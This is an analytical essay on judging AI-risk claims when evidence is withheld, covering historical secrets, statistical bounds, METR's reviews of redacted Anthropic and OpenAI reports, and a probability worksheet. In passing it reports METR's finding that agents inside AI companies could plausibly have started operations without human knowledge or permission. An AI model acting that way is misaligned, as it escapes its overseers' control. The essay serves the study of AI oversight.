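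Anyone who overheard Teller ask in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but didn't hear the answer, would have been much more frightened than the physicists were. He could raise the worry in one sentence, but answering it took a technical report about secret bomb physics. A leak from a secret project is therefore more likely to include the insiders' fears than the calculations that reassured them. The same could be true of the AI employees who told reporters that unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain.

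Insiders can also be wrong when they reassure one another. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release as much energy as about 6 million tonnes of TNT. The actual figure was about 15 million tonnes, mainly because they had underestimated how much one form of lithium would add to the explosion. Fallout from the test made islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The calculation about igniting the atmosphere was a different one with its own margin for error, but Castle Bravo shows why outsiders should want to check even sincere assurances.

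### Why the cases do not give a rate

| Case | What was withheld | What outsiders suspected | What emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research | Most results | Important findings, or nothing worth publishing | The main project largely failed, though most of the work is still private |
| The 2019 forecast | Reasons for expecting AGI within 20 years | Real insight, or a convenient lie | The forecast looks better, but the reasons remain unknown |
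| GPT-2 | The full model, for nine months | A serious danger, or a publicity stunt | Little sign of misuse, and other groups could build it |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The model, from general release | A serious danger, or another GPT-2 | An attack on HAWK that experts had missed |
| Toxin type H | The genetic sequence | An untreatable poison | Existing antitoxins work, but less efficiently |
| H5N1 | Full details of two experiments | A flu that was both contagious and extremely deadly | It spread between ferrets, but those infected through the air survived |
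| Igniting the atmosphere | The calculation | After the war, a small chance that the first bomb would destroy the Earth | A strong argument that it could not happen |

The number of rows in which the secret proved disappointing depends heavily on which cases someone chooses, so it doesn't show that secrets usually disappoint. Adding the atomic bomb itself, which Flerov correctly inferred from a gap in the journals, would put an enormous secret on the list. A longer list would have the same problem, because the nature of a secret affects whether outsiders ever learn what it was.

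With both GPT-2 and type H, the withheld material was more likely to come out if it was less serious than people feared. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model partly because the tests had been reassuring, and it had warned in August that a bad result or misuse of a smaller version could change its plans. If the model had turned out to be very dangerous, it might still be private and so missing from the table's resolved cases. The scientists who studied type H withheld its sequence because there was no antitoxin. By that reasoning, they would have gone on withholding it if the toxin had turned out to be untreatable.

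Some dangerous results may never have come out. In 2001, Australian researchers published a genetic change that allowed mousepox, a relative of smallpox, to kill vaccinated mice. Lewis and colleagues mention stories from the time about other scientists who obtained surprising and possibly hazardous results, threw away their virus stocks and published nothing. Outsiders can't check these stories, but if they are true, some of the most worrying results in the field are missing from every list of resolved cases.

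Some withheld material that amounted to nothing also never comes out. MIRI told its donors that its main project had failed, which few organisations would be eager to do. A company can drop an unsuccessful project without telling anyone, and a person who hinted at a private argument in 2019 can stop mentioning it.

Suppose there are 100 secrets, of which 20 are sound and hazardous, 30 are sound and safe to publish, and 50 are worthless. If 10% of the hazardous secrets, 80% of the safe ones and 20% of the worthless ones eventually come out, outsiders will see 2 hazardous, 24 safe and 10 worthless secrets, or 36 in all. Someone who counted only those 36 would think that about 6% of secrets were hazardous and 28% were worthless, when the true figures are 20% and 50%.

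These cases can't show how often people hint at a reason they don't have (b). They are more useful for judging the rule someone follows in withholding new material. If a company says it will publish a safety result once it has fixed the problem, the results it publishes will mostly concern problems it could fix, so a long record of them should do little to reassure anyone about the results it is still withholding.

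## Correcting for the gaps from outside

Past disclosures don't show what share of reasons people withhold, so an outsider who wants to correct the published case has to assume something about the missing part. Strong assumptions give a precise answer that may be badly wrong, while weaker ones give a wide range that is sometimes still narrow enough to settle a decision.

### Counting a published reason more than once

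Pollsters use reweighting to correct for missing answers. If only half of the young people they call pick up the phone, they count each young person's answer twice. A reader can try the same with arguments. Suppose a reader has found six published reasons to think the risk of catastrophe is high and eight to think it is low, and believes that people publish 60% of the alarming reasons they have and 80% of the reassuring ones. Dividing six by 0.6 and eight by 0.8 gives an estimated ten reasons on each side, so the full case looks evenly balanced even though the published one leaned towards safety.

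How much the unpublished reasons change a reader's probability depends on how strong the reasons are. If the reader starts at even odds and each reason doubles or halves them, the published reasons alone give odds of 1 to 4, or 20%, while the full set gives 50%.

The weak point is the 60%, which is a guess. If the true rate could be anything from 40% to 80%, the six alarming reasons imply a total of between 7.5 and 15. With ten reassuring reasons on the other side, the probability is between 15% and 97%. That range is so wide partly because doubling the odds for every reason is too much when many of the reasons share premises. If each reason changes the odds by a factor of only 1.2, the range is 39% to 71%. Chance also affects which reasons get published, so even a reader who knew that the rate was 60% could easily be wrong by two or three about the total.

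Reweighting works only if the withheld reasons resemble published ones of the same kind. If researchers hold back their best ideas and post the rest, counting the posted ones twice gives the right number of reasons but understates their strength. And if nobody publishes a certain kind of reason, such as a detailed account of how to combine two techniques into something much more powerful, there are no examples to reweight, just as a pollster who reaches no young people has no responses from them to reweight.

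The method is safest when most arguments of a given kind get published. Arguments that advanced AI will be hard to control are seldom dangerous to publish, so a reader might estimate that 80% to 100% of them are published. Six published arguments would then imply a total of at most 7.5.

### Estimating the filter from what got through

In some fields, researchers can estimate the rates instead of guessing them. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maximilian Kasy showed how in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019). Publication bias is the tendency of authors and journals to publish striking results more readily than dull ones.

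One of Andrews and Kasy's methods uses repeated experiments. Suppose researchers repeat many published experiments at the same size as the originals. In 30 cases the original found an effect and the repeat did not, and in three cases the repeat found an effect and the original did not. If journals published everything, the two counts would be about equal, because only chance would decide which of two equally good experiments came first. The imbalance suggests that journals are about ten times as likely to publish a positive finding as a negative one. Andrews and Kasy applied a fuller version of this method to laboratory experiments in economics and estimated that statistically significant results, which chance alone would rarely produce, were more than 30 times as likely to be published as other results.

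Their other method compares studies of different sizes on the same question and needs no repeats. Results from small studies should vary more than results from large ones, but have a similar average. If nearly all the published small studies report big effects, the small studies that found little probably went unpublished. This assumes that researchers don't choose small studies for questions where the effect really is big.

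Once analysts have the rates, they can correct individual results. The correction is large for a finding that is barely significant, since slightly worse luck would probably have kept it from being published, and almost zero for a finding far past the significance threshold.

These methods need many studies that measure something comparable and report how precise they are. But there are perhaps a few dozen serious arguments about AI risk, and they address different questions. Nobody can rerun an argument with a fresh sample, and an argument has no margin of error. An analyst could give each one a score, but the result would depend on how the analyst chose the scores.

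Analysts can check some of the evidence for unpublished results. If twenty laboratories measured how often the same kind of attack gets past a model's safeguards, and reported how many attempts each had made, an analyst could check whether small tests with bad results were missing and correct the attack's success rate, which is one number in the published case for AI risk.

### Bounds

Charles Manski, another economist, has spent much of his career studying what people can conclude from incomplete data without guessing why it is incomplete. In one of his examples, researchers interviewed 106 homeless men in Minneapolis in 1985. Six months later they could find only 64 of the men, of whom 21, or 33%, had a home. The other 42 might all have still been homeless, or might all have found homes, so the share of the whole group with a home was between 21 and 63 out of 106, or between 20% and 59%.

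These limits, called bounds, hold no matter why the men were missing. Manski warns more generally that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, so he recommends starting with the weakest assumptions and seeing what can be concluded from them.

A reader can limit how much hidden arguments might change a probability only by assuming limits on their strength, because an argument could in principle move a probability almost to 0 or 100%. Suppose the published case supports a 20% probability of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the reader thinks the hidden reasons together have a likelihood ratio between 1/3 and 5. Multiplying the odds by 1/3 gives 1 to 12, and multiplying them by 5 gives 5 to 4, so the probability is between about 8% and 56%.

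The reader can then add assumptions one at a time. Someone convinced that the hidden reasons are alarming on balance can raise the lower limit to 20%. Someone who thinks the hidden arguments are mostly poor might cut the upper ratio from 5 to 2, which lowers the upper limit to 33%. Each assumption narrows the range, and a critic can see which one to dispute.

Whether a range from 8% to 56% is useful depends on the decision. If a precaution costs a twentieth as much as the harm it would prevent, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm is above 5%. The whole range is above 5%, so the hidden reasons don't affect the decision. If the precaution costs a quarter as much as the harm, the threshold is 25%, which falls inside the range, so the decision depends on reasons the reader can't see.

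It often helps to turn the calculation round and ask how strong the hidden reasons would have to be to change the decision.

| The precaution is worth taking above | On the published 20%, the reader would | Hidden likelihood ratio that would reverse this | Within the range of 1/3 to 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Take it | Below 0.21 | No |
| 10% | Take it | Below 0.44 | Yes |
| 25% | Not take it | Above 1.33 | Yes |
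| 60% | Not take it | Above 6 | No |

This needs less guesswork than a full set of bounds. A reader with a 25% threshold only has to ask whether the hidden reasons might favour danger by four to three, and it would be rash to rule that out. With a 5% threshold, the hidden reasons would have to favour safety by almost five to one to overturn the decision.

When the threshold is inside the range, Manski has often recommended choosing the option whose worst mistake is smallest. Suppose the harm is 100 units, so a precaution with a 25% threshold has a burden of 25. If the true probability is 8%, taking the precaution wastes 17 units, because it prevents an expected loss of only 8. If the true probability is 56%, not taking it loses 31. Under this rule the precaution is therefore worth taking, although it was not at the published 20%. In a simple case like this one, the rule amounts to using the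 midpoint of the range, which is 32%. The result therefore depends on limits that the reader picked, so readers should set the limits before seeing which decision they lead to.

### Stating how much is private

Outsiders could set tighter limits if people with private reasons said how much those reasons mattered to them. In the 2019 dispute over timelines, one participant proposed that forecasters publish their probabilities, say what percentage of their reasoning rests on technical views they won't share, and explain the rest. The participant thought this would have few downsides, whereas secrecy made researchers more likely to be wrong, wasted effort on rediscovering one another's arguments, and damaged the field's credibility with outsiders.

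If a forecaster says what percentage of their reasoning is private, we can convert it into probabilities. Suppose a forecaster started at 10%, ended at 50%, and says that half of the change came from private reasons. The odds went from 1 to 9 to even, so all the reasons together multiplied them by 9. Since 3 times 3 is 9, the public and private reasons each multiplied the odds by 3. The public reasons took the forecaster from 10% to 25%, and the private ones from 25% to 50%. It would be simpler if forecasters gave both the probability they hold and the one they would hold without the private reasons.

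A reader at 20% who trusted this forecaster completely, and had not yet given their opinion any weight, could multiply the odds by the same factor of 3 and move to 43%. Most readers should move less, because the 3 is the forecaster's judgement of an argument that nobody else has checked. But it gives readers an upper limit from someone who knows the argument, and they don't have to estimate how often people hint at reasons they don't have. It also prevents double counting, since the forecaster has separated the private argument from the rest.

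The objection is that even this much disclosure can help competitors find the idea. Another participant pointed out that if the Space Shuttle had really had a secret use, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew that they didn't, even if they might never have found it from scratch. A respected researcher who says that half of a forecast rests on a private idea tells competitors that there is something to look for, and if the researcher is known to work on one technique, they also know where to look. Changes in the private share reveal even more. If it jumps from 10% to 60% in the month after a particular experiment, attentive readers can tell which experiment caused the change.

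This objection is stronger for individuals and small teams than for large groups. An organisation could publish the average private share of fifty forecasters once a year, and a competitor would learn very little from it.

### Asking someone who has seen the rest

People in the same dispute suggested a go-between. If Alice won't tell Bob a dangerous secret, she can tell Carol, whom they both trust, and Carol can tell Bob how serious it is. AI companies have begun doing something similar with outside evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. In October it started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's.

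METR has often said whether the material companies removed from its publications, or from their own, mattered to its conclusions. These statements are about the closest thing outsiders have to a measurement of what is missing. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the redactions: details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone.

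METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. METR read the report with and without the redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. Only two mattered to its assessment. They covered an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the effective computing power behind Opus 4 and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed with Anthropic about Opus 4 based on the evidence in the report, but its agreement about Opus 4.1 relied on redacted information. An outsider can therefore check much of the argument for Opus 4 but has to rely on METR's judgment for Opus 4.1.

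Anthropic removed five passages from the public version of its report on a later model, Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, found that these passages had no large influence on its conclusions. METR thought that publishing them would have some downside for Anthropic and would not improve public understanding much, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. But Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften criticisms. METR did not review whether those answers should have been public. The finding that the redactions were unimportant therefore covers only the redacted passages, and much other relevant material may never have been in the document.

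The difference was greater a few weeks later in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which dealt with the danger that Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions, yet Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but called the evidence in the report inadequate to establish this. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and by the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field, so a company's conclusion can be probably true even when its published argument is weak.

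Evaluators also have reasons to be gentle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies could have material redacted, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through without this being disclosed, so a reader can't know whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR says that it needs good relations with the companies, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. It takes no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

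| Date | Subject | What companies removed | Whether METR thought it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Checklist details, reasoning extracts, context on an interim report | No |
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Details of training and of how the models differ | Little for Opus 4, but yes for Opus 4.1 |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages | Not much |
| February to March 2026 | Agents inside four companies | Various non-public details | Not unless the report said so |
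| November 2026 | How far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Yes |

Anthropic could also have redacted or vetoed a shorter METR review in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

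If every missing reason were in passages that METR had read and found unimportant, the bounds would be much narrower. A reader whose estimate is 20% might replace the range of 1/3 to 5 with one of 4/5 to 5/4 and get 17% to 24%, which would settle even the decision with a 25% threshold. But no document contains every missing reason, so a reader can reasonably narrow the range only for the one question that the document covers.

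### The November redactions

The last row of the table differs from the others. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news site's summary of the assessment, lists what METR saw but could not describe, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

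In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took this to imply that there was a stronger case than METR was allowed to make. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) But a stronger case can mean better evidence for the same number or evidence for a higher number, and here the published figures fit the first reading better.

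METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main analysis of benchmark scores, which it published, gave 1.9 times. So METR's estimate, made after seeing the hidden evidence, was very close to the one from the published scores alone. The hidden evidence may still have done much to persuade METR to settle near 2. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. But METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it does not seem to have been conclusive.

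A reader who accepts METR's figure has therefore already counted the redacted evidence on that question and should not adjust further for the redactions. But METR published no forecasts for future models and could not describe bottlenecks or forecasts, so estimates of how soon AI will take over most AI research should keep wide bounds.

Readers can directly compare one public text with its private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public sentence was accurate but somewhat more reassuring than the full text.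 In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In this case, full access made little difference to the estimate of present danger but more to the estimate of how close the next stage was.

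Anthropic has also kept reassuring evidence private. When Claude Mythos Preview was much more capable than expected, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI. It had interviewed the people involved, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic describing those interviews as its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was least able to back up publicly, because the details of the advance were sensitive. If that explanation was right, the full record gave more reason than the jump in scores did to think runaway AI research was still some way off at the time.

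A UK House of Commons committee asked to see what was missing from the November assessment, and Anthropic refused. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to the committee dated 4 December, White (2026) accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. A refusal to inform officials can be a bad sign, as it was when Thorstad's contacts would not take their worries to a health agency. It is a weaker sign here because Anthropic had already shown the evidence to an outsider who could say whether the conclusions followed from it.

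### Prices and conduct

People who won't reveal a secret may still act on it. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian was working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He wanted to know which metal fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but colleagues who knew would not tell him. So he looked up which companies produced each of the likely metals and compared their share prices. By his later account, the Lithium Corporation of America stood out because its shares had risen several times over. Lithium was indeed the fuel. Alchian circulated a memo called "The Stock Market Speaks", and within days RAND told him to withdraw it.

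Newhard repeated the exercise in *The Stock Market Speaks: How Dr. Alchian Learned to Build the Bomb* (2014). He found that Lithium Corporation shares rose 28% in March 1954, the month of the Castle Bravo test, and 461% over the year.

Alchian's problem was unusually well suited to the method. He had a short list of possible answers, each connected to a few companies, and one of those companies was small enough for a secret government order to transform its profits. Suppose there were five candidate metals, all equally likely, and shares in the right metal's producer were ten times as likely to rise as shares in the others. A rise in lithium shares would then, by itself, increase the probability that lithium was the right metal from 20% to 71%.

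Researchers can't use share prices in the same way to judge the risk of AI catastrophe, because investors gain from predicting profits and nobody could collect on a correct bet that civilisation will end. A rising price for an AI company or a chip maker mostly reflects the money that investors expect from AI. That is some evidence about when advanced AI will arrive, but almost none about whether people will be able to control it.

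Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tried to get around this in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) by looking at interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect it to kill them. If investors widely expected either outcome soon, lenders would demand higher inflation-adjusted interest rates. Low long-term rates would suggest that the market did not expect transformative AI soon. But a high rate would not show which outcome investors expected, and government borrowing and many other things also affect rates. The argument also works only if the relevant secrets have reached people who trade on a large scale, because a few hundred researchers with alarming results can't move the world's interest rates.

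What the companies do may be more useful, provided that they give something up by doing it and would be unlikely to do it without the secret knowledge. Heavy spending on computers fails the second test, since optimism alone can explain it. Giving a new model to almost all staff while repeatedly delaying its public release would be more informative. Brinsa describes the date when most employees received a model as one of the most useful in METR's assessment. Outsiders usually see only the launch date, so they learn late what companies can do, even when nobody is hiding anything about danger.

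### Comparing insiders with outsiders

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Some signatories have seen evidence that the public hasn't, and many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. The letter can therefore look like a judgment of the unpublished evidence by people who have seen it.

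The letter is some evidence of that kind. But it isn't obvious which employees to count, and 1,100 signatures would be 11% of a workforce of 10,000 and less than 4% of one of 30,000. Many signatories have probably not seen any secret results about danger, since companies restrict access to those even among their own staff. The letter also asks for tools to control the pace, which someone could reasonably request whether they think the risk is 5% or 50%.

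Comparing insiders with outsiders is also difficult because the people who join AI laboratories differed from everyone else before they saw any private information. Someone who thinks AI is overrated is unlikely to join a company founded on the opposite belief. Someone who thinks it will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, or may join to make it safer. The most natural recruit believes that AI will soon be extremely powerful and that people can probably control it. So insiders would expect powerful AI sooner than outsiders do even if the laboratories had no secrets. They could be more or less optimistic about control than outsiders, depending on how many of them joined because they were worried.

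Employees' views also change for reasons other than hidden evidence. New employees spend all day with colleagues who think AI is the most important thing in the world, and they acquire a financial stake in AI's success. The most worried may resign, which makes the remaining staff look calmer. People who lose faith in the technology also leave for other work.

The best remedy is to follow people who join a laboratory over time, alongside similar people who never join. Suppose new recruits put the chance of a catastrophe at 30% on their first day, and comparable outsiders put it at 20%. A year later the recruits say 36% and the outsiders 26%. The gap is still ten points, so there is no sign that the laboratory's secrets are alarming. If the recruits had instead said 45%, nine points of their rise would need another explanation, and hidden evidence would be one possibility. A survey taken only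 once would find a gap in both cases and could easily mislead its readers.

Nobody seems to have published such a survey, but METR's autumn project resembles part of one. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, most of them concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. A tendency of worried people to become evaluators can explain the team's initial views, but not this change. The team also saw new public models during those weeks, so the hidden evidence can't account for all of it. It would have helped if METR had asked colleagues outside the project for their estimates at the beginning and the end.

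Mowshowitz changed his views only slightly after reading the assessment. Insiders had been warning loudly for some time that their private information was grim, and he had already taken that into account. Someone who had ignored those warnings would have needed to change their views much more.

### A worksheet for one claim

The table works through the claim that by the end of 2029 AI systems will do most of the research at a leading AI company without people directing them. All the probabilities and ratios are invented, and readers should replace them with their own.

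| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name the decisions that depend on the claim, with their thresholds | Whether a government should hire its own inspectors (worth it above 10%), and whether it should impose a strict legal limit on automated AI research (worth it above 50%) |
| Estimate the probability from published arguments, leaving out the opinions of people with private access | 30% |
| Add what people with access have concluded, once | METR's finding that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast, partly because of AI. Likelihood ratio 1.5, which gives 39% |
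| List what is still hidden | The redacted bottlenecks and forecasts, and comparable figures from other companies |
| Set limits on how strong it could be | A likelihood ratio between 2/3 and 2 |
| Calculate the bounds | 30% to 56% |
| Check for conduct or insider opinion not yet counted | The employees' letter, which overlaps with METR's finding and says little about 2029. No change |
| Compare the bounds with the thresholds | Hire the inspectors. The limit remains undecided |

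A reader could object to the 1.5, because METR measured the recent speed of progress at one company, while the claim is about how far automation will go. Without the 1.5, and with the same bounds on the hidden part, the range would be 22% to 46%. The inspectors would still be worth hiring, but the limit would no longer pass its threshold anywhere in the range.

With the 1.5 included, the limit becomes worthwhile only if the hidden evidence has a likelihood ratio above about 1.6. The reader could then ask an evaluator such as METR whether the redacted material on bottlenecks makes automation by 2029 look much more likely than the published material does. An evaluator with permission to answer could say yes or no without describing any bottlenecks, although even that would give Anthropic's competitors a small clue.
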